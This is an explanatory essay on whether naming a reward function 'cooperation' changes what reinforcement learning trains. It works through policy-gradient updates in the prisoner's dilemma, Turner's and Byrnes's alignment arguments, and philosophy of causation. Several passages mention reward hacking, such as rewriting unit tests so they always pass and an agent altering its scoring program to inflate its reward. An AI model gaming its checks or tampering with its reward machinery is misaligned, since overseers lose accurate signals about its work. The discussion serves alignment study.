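# Whether Describing a Reward as "Cooperation" Has Any Effect in Training

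## How a reward changes a policy, and where its description sits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a separate piece of code turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. Designers usually introduce the reward code with a word for what it rewards, such as "cooperation", "honesty" or "helpfulness", rather than with its formula. In the basic set-up, though, the training algorithm receives only the number, which may track a different property from the one the word names. This raises the questions of whether the description affects what the program learns, and whether the property it names does.

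In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma over repeated rounds. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One of the four rewards they tried was the sum of the two players' payoffs, which many people would call a reward for cooperation. The prompt that explained the rules never used the words "cooperation" and "defection", so nothing the model read revealed what the reward was for. The model still learned to cooperate, and it went on to cooperate regardless of the game.

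A habit of cooperating in every game differs from a disposition to raise the sum of payoffs, because the two lead to different choices in any game where the joint payoff is highest when somebody defects. This difference complicates two possible explanations of what the model learned. One is that it learned cooperation because the reward was about cooperation. The other is that some reward values were larger than others, and any further description is only commentary.

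### The policy-gradient update

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces any reinforcement learning problem to three signals between an agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. The state is the information the agent has when it acts, which in a repeated game might be the moves so far. The reward function takes the state and the action and returns a number. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, often with later rewards discounted. The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy by changing its parameters, which in a language model are the network's weights.

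A description of the reward can be part of the state, though it is not itself one of the three signals. A language model's state includes its prompt, so a description in the prompt reaches the model, but one that appears only in a comment beside the reward code does not.

Policy-gradient methods make actions more or less probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives its update in one line:

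$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate (the size of the steps), and G for the return from moment t onwards. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action the agent took more probable. The algorithm multiplies that direction by the return and takes a step. If the return is negative, the step goes the opposite way and the action becomes less probable, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out.

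One step is easy to do by hand. Take a policy with a single parameter z, a logit, that plays one round and cooperates with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At z = 0 the probability of cooperating is 0.5. Suppose the agent cooperates and the reward function returns 1. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is 0.5 here. With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, from 0 to 0.5, and the probability rises to about 0.62. With a reward of −1, the logit would fall to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38. A reward of 0 would change nothing.

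This update used the current probability, the action, the reward and the learning rate. The name REINFORCE lists the terms of the update, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as "REward Increment = nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility." The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the return minus a reference value called the baseline.

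The baseline deserves a moment, because without it the formula can look broken. Write R_C for the reward after cooperating and R_D for the reward after defecting. With probability p the agent cooperates and the logit moves by (1 − p)R_C; with probability 1 − p it defects and the logit moves by −pR_D. At a learning rate of 1 the average movement is therefore

$$p(1-p)(R_C - R_D)$$

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the average update, but a single update can still move the policy far in the wrong direction. If cooperating earns 6 and defecting earns 5, an agent at z = 0 that happens to defect gets a logit of −2.5 and now cooperates with probability 0.08, although cooperating was the better move. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 from the rewards fixes this, because either move then raises the logit by 0.25.

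Longer episodes add another kind of noise, because the update weights each move by everything the agent earns from that moment on, whether or not the move caused it. A defection midway through a high-scoring game therefore gets credit for the later rounds too, and it takes many games to average out such errors. Practical methods refine this update. Tennant and colleagues, for example, used proximal policy optimization (PPO). According to *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025), PPO improves on REINFORCE with a learned baseline and with clipping, which lets the trainer reuse data from a slightly older policy. In PPO, as in REINFORCE, the reward enters the update as a number.

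### Three rewards with one name

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Three programmers each write a reward function for this game and name it "cooperation". The first gives the agent 1 if the agent itself cooperates. The second thinks cooperation is whatever leaves the pair better off, and gives the agent the sum of both players' payoffs. The third thinks of cooperation as acting in concert, and gives the agent 1 if both players make the same move.

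| Agent | Partner | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Own-move reward | Joint-payoff reward | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The matching reward pays in full for mutual defection, but this apparent mistake may never show up in training. If the partner always cooperates, cooperating earns exactly 1 more than defecting under all three functions (1 against 0, 6 against 5, and 1 against 0), so the average update is p(1 − p) in each case. If the trainer also subtracts the policy's current average reward as a baseline, the individual updates match too, because the remaining reward is 1 − p after cooperation and −p after defection under every function. Three runs with the same random draws will then produce exactly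 the same policy.

Against a partner who always defects, cooperating gains 1 under the own-move reward and 3 under the joint-payoff reward, but loses 1 under the matching reward. From z = 0, the average first step is +0.25, +0.75 and −0.25, respectively. The agent with the matching reward therefore learns to defect, even though its reward function is named "cooperation".

When an agent has a mix of partners it cannot tell apart, the matching reward favours cooperating only if more than half of them cooperate. An agent that can tell them apart does best under that reward by copying each partner, but under the other two reward functions it does best by cooperating with everyone.

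### The word, the code and the property

People use "the cooperation reward" for several different things, and the dispute over descriptions is hard to follow until one separates them.

The description is the wording attached to the reward, such as the function's name, a comment, or a line in a specification. The implemented reward is the function that training computes, such as the matching column in the table. The intended property is what the designers mean by the description. They may mean giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit the partner. None of the three columns captures exactly that, though the own-move reward comes close in this game.

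The tracked property is one that the implemented reward varies with across the situations met in training. It depends on the partners as much as on the code. When every partner cooperates, the agent matches its partner exactly when it cooperates, so the matching reward varies perfectly with both matching and the agent's own cooperation. If a few partners defect, the reward still varies perfectly with matching but no longer with the agent's cooperation.

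The learned property is the one that the trained policy's behaviour depends on, and it shows only in new situations. After training on the matching reward with cooperative partners, the one-logit policy above will also cooperate with a defector, because it has no input that identifies its partner. A larger policy that sees the partner's last move might learn to cooperate with everyone or to copy that move, and the training rewards alone do not determine which.

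The experiment by Tennant and colleagues shows how close such a tie can be. Its payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the two players' payoffs summed to 6 when both cooperated, 4 when one defected and 2 when both did. The sum is therefore 2, plus 2 for each player who cooperates. Within a single round, the part of the joint-payoff reward that depended on the agent's move was twice the own-move reward. A model that just learned to cooperate would have scored as well in that round as one that computed the sum. This makes it unsurprising that the model cooperated regardless of the game, but doesn't prove that the tie is the reason.

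Alignment researchers have names for some of these gaps. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" for cases where a reward function rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended, as when a program earns points for passing unit tests by replacing them with a line that always reports success. He uses "goal misgeneralization" for the gap between the reward function and what the agent comes to value from it. His clearest example is a person who refuses an addictive drug that the brain's reward system would score highly. Neither definition depends on how the reward function is described.

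Byrnes also observes that almost every reward function in the literature depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. This is true of all three columns of the table, so none of them includes the motive behind a move, which the designers may consider part of cooperation.

### What would count as an effect

The claim that a description "has an effect" is causal. On the interventionist account, which James Woodward sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2023), X causes Y, roughly, if changing X in the right way would change Y. A barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle would not cause a storm.

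A designer who wants cooperation tends to name the reward function "cooperation" and also to write code that rewards cooperating. Across many projects, the name would therefore correlate with cooperative policies even if it had no effect on them. Testing whether it has an effect requires changing the name without changing the code.

Woodward sets four requirements for a proper intervention on X to test its effect on Y. The intervention must fix the value of X entirely by itself. It must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not come from something that influences Y by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y. He illustrates a bypass with the placebo effect, where giving patients a drug helps them recover although the drug itself does nothing. The causal effect is the difference in Y between setting X one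 way and setting it the other, in the same background circumstances. Where chance plays a part, one compares averages. Training involves chance through the starting weights and the sampled actions, so a fair test either repeats each condition over many runs or gives both conditions the same random draws.

Testing whether the description matters requires changing the words while keeping the code, the partners and the random draws the same. To test whether the property matters, the experimenter keeps the words and changes what the reward varies with. In the small game, renaming the function leaves the policy exactly as it was, because the name is in the source code and no part of the training process reads it. Putting the matching code under the old name, with partners who defect, turns a cooperator into a defector. So a null result for the words would be no evidence that it is pointless to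 ask what a reward is about.

The property experiment is the harder one to run cleanly. Swapping the reward code may leave the tracked property unchanged, as with the partner who always cooperates, and changing the partners may change the property without any edit to the code. Replacing one reward with the other also changes the size of the steps, because the joint-payoff reward runs from 2 to 6 and the own-move reward from 0 to 1. Without a baseline, one cooperative move against a cooperator raises the agent's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to about 0.62 under the own-move reward and to about 0.95 under the joint-payoff reward. A difference between the finished policies might therefore come from the scale of the rewards, and the experimenter would have to rescale them before attributing the difference to the property.

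The property can affect the policy only through the reward numbers, so a test of its effect must let those numbers vary. An experimenter who changed the property but held every number fixed would find no effect for that reason alone. Woodward's last condition allows for this, since it does not require holding fixed the causes along the path. The same goes for words whenever something in the training process reads them and produces numbers based on them.

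A reward's description can influence the people who train the policy. A programmer told to reward cooperation writes different code from one told to reward winning, and a team that believes its reward is about cooperation may choose gentler training partners or stop training sooner. By Woodward's standard, these are effects on the policy. The dispute is only about whether the description has any further effect once people have made their choices and the training run is under way.

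There are three main views on whether a reward's description affects training. The first is that only the computed number has an effect, so renaming the function changes nothing in the trained policy. The second agrees about the name but holds that training responds to the property the reward tracks across many situations, and that this property is what the reward is about, whether cooperation or something else. The third is that the words have an effect when something reads them, either the learner itself or a language model acting as judge. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used such a judge. Its reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma combined the game's payoffs with a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the player's moral reasoning.

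## First view: the description has no effect and only the computed number does

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" before anyone had shown that those parts understood anything or had goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine, in a summary with the same title, explains them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

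McDermott thought that naming things by their purpose is useful in ordinary programming. A programmer who writes a routine called "sort" knows what sorting is and can check the output. But nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program that understands, so anyone who accepted the name "UNDERSTAND" for a program's main loop was assuming what the researcher needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. The researcher could also choose a name that describes what the code does, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER". By that standard, a reward function that returns 1 when two players make the same move should have a name like "same-move", and its programmer would have to argue separately that it rewards cooperation.

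Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the complaint to tests. After the best programs outscored people on a benchmark called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language. Mitchell objects that such benchmarks test only narrow versions of the skills they are named after, and that programs can score well on many of them through shortcuts, meaning statistical patterns that give right answers without the skill. The same objection can be made to a reward function, since it also turns behaviour into a score.

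Alex Turner, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), has made McDermott's charge against his own field. He objects to the word "reward", among others, because in everyday English a reward is something people want, so the word suggests that a trained program will want it too. He has tried "cognition-updater" as a replacement. Some readers replied that specialists already know what they mean by such terms, and that a loaded word does harm only where an argument depends on it. One can test for that by replacing the word with a neutral phrase and checking whether the argument still works.

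### The renaming argument

The same substitution works on a training run. Change the function's name from "cooperation" to "G0034", delete the comments, and train again. The argument that this makes no difference has three premises:

1. The update uses the value that the reward function returns, and nothing else about the function.
2. Renaming the function leaves every value it returns unchanged.
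3. Nothing else in the run depends on the name. The starting weights, the environment, the learning rate and the random draws all stay as they were.

It follows that training produces the same policy. To see why, write θ with a subscript k for the policy's parameters after k updates, ω for the random draws in the next round of play, τ for the record of that play, and r for the reward function. Each step of training then has the form

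$$\tau_k = \text{play}(\theta_k, \omega_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \text{update}(\theta_k, \tau_k, r(\tau_k))$$

Both runs start from the same parameters. If their parameters still match after k updates, the same random draws produce the same play and the same rewards, so their parameters also match after the next update. The two runs therefore have the same parameters throughout training.

The proof uses the reward function only on play that occurs in training, so it also holds if we replace the function with another that returns the same values on that play. The own-move and matching rewards returned the same values when the partner always cooperated.

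Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, gives a more concrete version of this argument. He imagines a network learning to predict the value of each move in Pac-Man, with negative rewards for bumping into ghosts and positive ones for eating dots. These events change the network's weights, but the network has no access to the reward function. Someone could overwrite the function's code after each update and restore it before the next, and the trained network would be the same. If removing the code between updates makes no difference, it is hard to see how the function's name could matter.

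### Reward as a chisel

Turner goes further and describes a loss function as a tool that chisels computations into a network. He often discusses loss, the number that training reduces, and uses the term more or less interchangeably with reward. On his account, a reward function doesn't have to express what its designers want, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

His example is a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs, who may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't particularly want lifted paws, but rewarding them leads to a dog that stands on command. "A reward for lifting paws" describes the treats accurately but is a poor guide to the trainer's goal, while "a reward for standing" conveys the goal but misdescribes what the dog is being rewarded for.

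Turner concludes from this that reward functions do not in themselves represent goals. He can imagine in detail how a loss function might supply updates that leave a network reasonably aligned with his goals, but not what it would mean for the loss function itself to be aligned with them. His conclusion is much stronger than the renaming argument supports, because someone could accept that the name has no effect and still think that the function represents cooperation well or badly.

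Turner thinks part of the trouble is that people use "loss" in four ways. They may mean the physical computation that runs during training, or the mathematical function that this computation approximates, which researchers prove theorems about. They may also mean a loss function that "represents" or "is aligned with" a goal, or an agent that cares about getting a low loss. Turner would keep the physical and mathematical senses and stop saying that loss functions represent goals. He would also have people specify what an agent "cares about", because wanting a low number in a particular memory register is different from wanting to make accurate predictions.

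### Three readings of "aligned with"

Turner imagines somebody announcing a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, asks what we should then expect to observe, and offers three readings.

The strictest is that an agent can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel. A single bad manuscript with an excellent score would refute this, and so would an agent that got its excellent score by altering the scoring program. Turner thinks that for a capable enough agent no physical scoring procedure could pass. However high the score for good behaviour, an agent that can reach the machinery could push the number higher by changing it. Penalties for tampering don't solve the problem, because they apply only until the tampering succeeds, and the inflated scores afterwards outweigh them. (Whether a trained system would want to do this is a separate question.)

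A looser reading is that, in some idealized version of the learning problem, only text that belongs in good novels achieves the lowest possible loss. This implies nothing about a real network, which has limited data and may never get near the optimum. For example, a reward of 1 for a good novel and 0 for anything else has exactly the right optimum, but a model that never produces a good novel by chance will receive only zeros, and training it with REINFORCE will never change it.

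On the remaining reading, the claim is a prediction that a model trained on this loss, in this particular set-up, will write good novels when prompted. That could be true even of a loss that fails the strictest reading. Language models learn to predict the next word of existing text, and a model can get a low prediction loss without writing anything, but the training might still produce a model that can write good novels.

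The phrase "a reward for cooperation" could mean that only cooperation scores well, that the best-scoring policy cooperates, or that training produces a cooperator. For the one-parameter policy trained on the matching reward, all three are true if the partner always cooperates and false if it always defects. So all three depend on the training situations as well as the reward function, and the third also depends on the learner.

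### Outer and inner alignment

Turner rejects the vocabulary that divides the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment originally meant matching the loss function to the programmer's intentions, and inner alignment meant matching the trained model's own objective to that loss function. Evan Hubinger, who helped formulate the terms, later redefined outer alignment as the problem of finding a reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable, and inner alignment as the problem of making training produce a model that does optimize for it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, treats the two as steps in a plan in which designers first develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has adopted it.

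All of these definitions require the reward function to produce the right updates and to be a suitable goal for the finished system. Turner considers the second requirement unnecessary and extremely hard to meet. He notes that researchers have not managed to write an objective that a powerful agent could safely maximize, even for making diamonds or for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing. He counts this as weak evidence against the whole approach. That assessment seems right, since the same failures would occur if the approach were sound but the problem difficult.

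Turner also argues that human values did not arise by people adopting their reward system's output as a goal. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, is not trying to set off his brain's reward system, although past rewards helped form the loyalty he acts on. Turner guesses that this provides about one bit of evidence against outer and inner alignment as a plan, which would double the odds against it.

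Hubinger has conceded part of the point. Turner quotes him as saying that the terminology is based on the assumption that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it. Hubinger calls this probably the biggest mistake he and his colleagues made in setting up the terms.

Hubinger privately gave Turner a weaker definition, under which the aim is a model with the goal that the reward function describes. Turner tests it by imagining an AI that runs mazes with a gold coin at the end of each, while a person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the AI reaches the coin. The AI learns to seek gold coins and ignore silver ones. The button presses were equally consistent with "touch a metal disc", but that doesn't matter under the weaker definition because the AI has the goal its designers intended. Turner has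 no great objection to this version. However, in his account of Hubinger's position, which Hubinger accepted as reasonable, the designers would in practice need further rewards to rule out silver coins.

The button presses in the story fit both goals, so only the designers' description makes gold the right answer. The description didn't cause the AI to seek gold. That goal must have come from the way this kind of network tends to learn. But without the description, nobody could tell whether the training had succeeded.

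### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Turner that it is a mistake to treat outer and inner alignment as two separate problems, each with its own solution. But he thinks it is still useful to say that a reward function fails to represent what its designer wants. Suppose a programmer wants an AI that tries to do X, writes a reward that depends only on the AI's external behaviour, and gets an AI that tries to do something else. Either the rewards did not match the behaviour the programmer wanted, or they did and the AI was doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. When there are few or no mismatches between the rewards and the wanted behaviour, Byrnes says, the reward function represents the designer's intention about as well as a reward based only on external behaviour can.

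This gives "represents" a meaning we can check. If the intended behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is that the agent cooperates, the own-move reward agrees with it in all four outcomes. The matching reward is wrong in the two outcomes where the partner defects. Those never occur if the partner always cooperates, so whether the matching reward represents the intention depends on which situations we count.

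Byrnes adds that once a reward fires exactly when the AI does X, replacing it with one that sometimes fires at other times would only make things worse. Training a dog to stand looks like a counterexample, since the trainer gives treats for lifted paws when the dog is not standing. Both can be true if Byrnes means a learner that already does X some of the time. A dog that never stands would never earn a treat for standing, so the trainer has to reward something else first.

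Turner accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward an AI for doing good things than for doing bad ones, and that someone training a chess program should just reward it for winning. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, compares the idea that training optimizes a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the chisel account to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. By that comparison, people can keep using "this reward is for cooperation" as an approximation where it works, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics. Turner has shown that the description can mislead, but he hasn't shown that it is meaningless.

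### The people who read the name

This is consistent with the renaming argument, because Byrnes compares the function with an idea in the designer's head, not with its label. But designers do read the label. McDermott assumed as much when he complained that a researcher who used a wishful name might mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

Suppose a programmer writes the matching reward and calls it "cooperation". A colleague reviewing the code sees that it gives the full reward when both players defect. Because of the name, the colleague takes this for a bug and changes the function to reward the agent's own cooperation, so the next agent learns to cooperate even with defectors. If the programmer had called the same code "matching", the colleague would have thought it was correct and left it unchanged, and the next agent would have learned to defect against defectors.

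A name can also mislead developers. A reviewer who trusts the word "cooperation" may never check the case where both players defect. Mitchell argues that human-sounding shorthand can unconsciously shape how even experts think about their systems. She gives examples, such as an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" every health-care text in the world in seconds, but she doesn't measure how much a name alone changes anyone's judgement. It is reasonable to expect names to affect what developers notice, but this evidence doesn't settle how large the effect is or whether it does more good than harm.

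Byrnes gives an example of a harmless description. Some agents contain a value function, which estimates future reward, and a programmer can add a comment saying that it is "supposed to" predict reward. The comment helps a reader understand why the update code is written the way it is. Whether the function predicts reward depends on the code and the training.

The renaming argument therefore applies to a single run that nobody interrupts. Over a whole project, the name will often affect whether people change the code for the next run.

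### What renaming leaves untested

Some programs can also read the description. Turner's Pac-Man network cannot, because it receives only game screens. But when a language model acts as judge and has the description in its prompt, the description is an input to the reward function. The reward is then r(s, a, d) instead of r(s, a), where d is the description. The second premise fails in this case because a new wording may change the score of the same response. The third fails if the learner itself reads the description, either in its prompt or in a file it can open, because it may then act differently and collect different rewards from unchanged code. Even a learner that reads no description may already have ideas about rewards when training begins. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would have no particular reason to think about reward. In 2025 he added that he had not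 understood then that pretraining, in which a language model first learns from large amounts of text, could lead it to think about reward.

The renaming argument is sound when nothing in training reads the description, but it doesn't test whether the property the description names has an effect. Suppose the one-parameter policy from the prisoner's dilemma still cooperates half the time and plays 100 rounds before any update, cooperating in 50 of them. The own-move reward gives out 50 ones and 50 zeros, and the average update is +0.25, as before. If the same 100 rewards are instead assigned to the rounds at random, cooperation and defection each earn 0.5 on average, and the expected update is zero. The learner receives the same numbers in both cases, but its expected update is towards cooperation only when the higher ones go to cooperative moves.

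## Second view: training responds to the property the reward tracks

People who hold the second view say that a reward is "for" cooperation, whatever the programmer named it, if it is reliably higher when the agent cooperates, because training then selects for cooperation. The random assignment broke this connection between high rewards and cooperative moves.

The connection has a place in the mathematics of the update. Write a = 1 when the agent cooperates and a = 0 when it defects. For the one-parameter policy, the gradient of the log-probability is then a − p, and the average update at a learning rate of 1 is

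$$\mathbb{E}[R\,(a-p)] = \operatorname{Cov}(R, a)$$

because the average of a is p. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.25 under the own-move reward and, on average, zero if the same rewards go to rounds at random. So for this policy, "the reward varies with cooperation" is more than commentary on the update, since the amount by which it varies is the average update.

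But the same formula raises a problem for this view. Suppose the agent cooperates by pressing a left-hand key. The reward then has exactly the same covariance with pressing the key as with cooperating. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, so anyone who says that training responded to cooperation has to explain why it didn't respond to the key press.

### Goals written as rewards

The idea that a number can stand for a purpose is old in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more ambitious hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues,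 2022) disputes this.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to specify what must be true of a goal for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over histories, since the world may involve chance.

Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The ranking must compare every pair of lotteries, and it must contain no cycles. If it puts A above B, it must still do so when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery C. And if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues add a condition on delay: putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only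 on that step. They prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here u is the utility of a history, t is its first step and h is the rest. For example, with the own-move reward and a constant discount of 0.9, cooperating and then defecting has utility 1, defecting and then cooperating 0.9, and cooperating twice 1.9.

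The theorem does not settle whether cooperation meets the five conditions. If a goal does meet them, a reward can express it without any description, in the precise sense that the reward ranks histories as the goal does. Two words therefore name the same goal whenever they imply the same ranking of all histories.

Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to an environment, so a goal also ranks histories that may never happen. By this definition, the three rewards called "cooperation" are different goals, even though they rank the available policies the same way when the partner always cooperates. The own-move reward ranks cooperating with a defector above mutual defection, while the matching reward does the reverse.

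The theorem connects a goal with a reward function. It doesn't establish what a policy learns from a limited selection of games, so the second view also needs a claim about what causes a policy to learn what it does.

### Whether cooperation can be a cause

The computer that runs the training responds to bits. When the own-move reward returns 1, the code has compared one stored value with another, and the whole update could be explained in terms of voltages. On that explanation, cooperation seems to have no more effect on training than the function's name does.

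Philosophers have long had a version of this worry about the mind, as *Determining the mental to physical relationship* describes. If physical states realize mental ones, physical explanations seem to be available for everything that happens, which leaves little for a pain or a belief to cause.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske describes a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass breaks because of the sound's physical properties, such as pitch and loudness. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break in the same way if they meant something else, or nothing.

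The name of a reward function has no effect on training, as the renaming argument established. Whether the reward tracks cooperation makes no difference in any single update either, because a reward of 1 after a cooperative move has the same effect whether the code checked the agent's own move or checked for a match. But it can make a difference over a whole run, because the policy comes out different if the higher rewards go to different moves.

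Dretske's account of how beliefs cause behaviour relies on a similar distinction between a single event and a history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Because pecking at the pellets is rewarded, learning connects that state to pecking. Dretske requires that the state be correlated with some feature of the environment, that the animal learn to produce the behaviour when in that state, and that it learn this partly because of the correlation.

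One can explain any single peck in terms of nerve cells, without mentioning red pellets. But explaining why the bird has a connection between that visual state and pecking requires mentioning them. If the visual state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. Similarly, one can explain an update without the word "cooperation", but the correlation between reward and cooperative moves helps explain why the finished policy cooperates.

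Stephen Yablo's work on mental causation offers an answer to the determined sceptic who replies that the history is made of bits as well. In his example from 1992, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo prefers to say that she pecked because it was red, and even says it is false that she pecked because it was scarlet. A cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it should leave out detail that made no difference. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

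The example depends on scarlet being one shade of red. Anything scarlet must be red, but red things can also be other shades. Philosophers call red the determinable and scarlet one of its determinates.

A programmer can store a cooperative move as a 1, a 0 or the letter C, and the policy will learn to cooperate in each case as long as the reward code follows the same convention. Saying that it learned to cooperate because a particular bit was set is therefore like saying that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet. The more proportional cause is that cooperative moves received higher rewards, which is true in every version of the program.

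But proportionality can also count against the word "cooperation", because a cause can be too general. "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" is wrong, since she wouldn't have pecked at a green one. Similarly, rewarding some other form of cooperation, such as keeping a promise or sharing information, would not have produced a policy that plays the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma. So for a run on this one game, the proportional cause is that higher rewards followed the game's cooperative move. "Cooperation" without qualification would be at the right level of generality only if the reward varied with cooperation across many different tasks and the outcome depended on what those tasks had in common.

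*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects to Yablo's solution, arguing that mental and physical states can't be related as red and scarlet are, partly because no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. Rewards raise the same difficulty, since mutual cooperation is a way of cooperating and also a way of matching one's partner, and neither of these is a kind of the other. However, the reasoning about storage formats survives the objection, because it needs only claims about what would have happened if the programmer had stored the moves differently. It also doesn't need Yablo's stronger verdict, since one can accept that the bits caused each update and still hold that cooperation explains what the differently coded runs share.

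### Selection of and selection for

The left-hand key is still a problem, because it goes with reward as closely as cooperation does. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrates a problem of this kind in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy that has several levels. Each level has holes in its floor, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. The toy contains balls of several sizes, and balls of the same size are the same colour. After a good shake, only the smallest balls have reached the bottom, and they are all green.

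The toy has selected balls that are both green and small. Sober says there was selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because their size got them through the holes. If someone had painted the small balls red, red balls would have reached the bottom.

The covariance formula describes selection *of*. It gives cooperation and the left key the same number, just as being green and being small go equally well with reaching the bottom. Finding out what the selection was *for* requires looking at the holes or, in training, at the code. If the code uses the move but not the key, swapping the keys leaves the rewards unchanged, so there was selection *for* cooperative moves and only selection *of* left-key presses.

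Training on the matching reward produces a cooperator when every partner cooperates. But the code compares the two moves, so by the same reasoning there was selection for matching and only selection of cooperation. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, the reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, so there was selection for raising that sum. When a programming agent's reward depends on passing unit tests, there is selection for passing tests and sometimes also selection of correct programs.

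Most reward code computes a stand-in for the concept that interests its designers, so if Sober's distinction is applied strictly, far fewer rewards are "about" those concepts. This result is compatible with the second view, which doesn't assume that the description of a reward is true. But it means that a correlation between reward and cooperation is not enough to show that training selected for cooperation.

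### Four ways to be about something

Suppose a team names the matching reward "cooperation" and trains an agent with partners who always cooperate. What that reward is about depends on what makes any signal about one thing rather than another, which philosophers have debated for decades.

The disjunction problem, as Jerry Fodor called it, has shaped much of the argument. On a dark night, somebody sees a distant cow and thinks "horse". If a thought is about whatever causes it, this thought is about horses or cows on dark nights, and the person has made no mistake. Any theory of this kind has to explain how a signal can be about horses alone, so that it can sometimes be wrong. A closely related problem arises when two properties always occur together, because a signal that correlates with one also correlates with the other.

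The simplest answer is that the reward is about cooperation because the team intended it to be. This solves the disjunction problem, since the team had only one of the two properties in mind. It also allows for mistakes, such as rewarding mutual defection.

Bowling and colleagues formalize this idea for the case where a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning. In that case, the ranking covers the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never sees. The team could rank the four outcomes of a round and compare that ranking with the reward's. The matching reward is the same for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which the team presumably would not rank equally.

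The account has two weaknesses. The team may never have thought about mutual defection, in which case their intention doesn't settle the question. Their intention, like the name, also affects training only through the choices they make.

**Covariation.** A second answer is that the reward is about whatever it varies with in training. This is the tracked property, which has the advantage of appearing in the update. But Fodor's problem applies fully. When partners always cooperate, the matching reward varies perfectly with the agent's cooperation, with matching and with a high joint payoff, so it cannot misrepresent any of them. "Reward hacking" would then have no meaning, because an agent that scored without cooperating would only show that the reward was about something wider.

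Once partners vary, the matching reward no longer correlates equally with matching and with the agent's own cooperation. Let a fraction q of the partners cooperate, and let the agent cooperate half the time regardless of its partner. The correlation between the reward and the agent's cooperation is then 2q − 1. It is 1 when every partner cooperates, 0.8 when one in ten defects and 0 when half defect, while the correlation with matching stays at 1. However, choosing the property that correlates best is an unhelpful way to decide what a reward is about. Every function correlates perfectly with its own output, so the best property is always the one the code computes. By that test, the matching reward would be about matching, and any reward would be about whatever produces a high reward.

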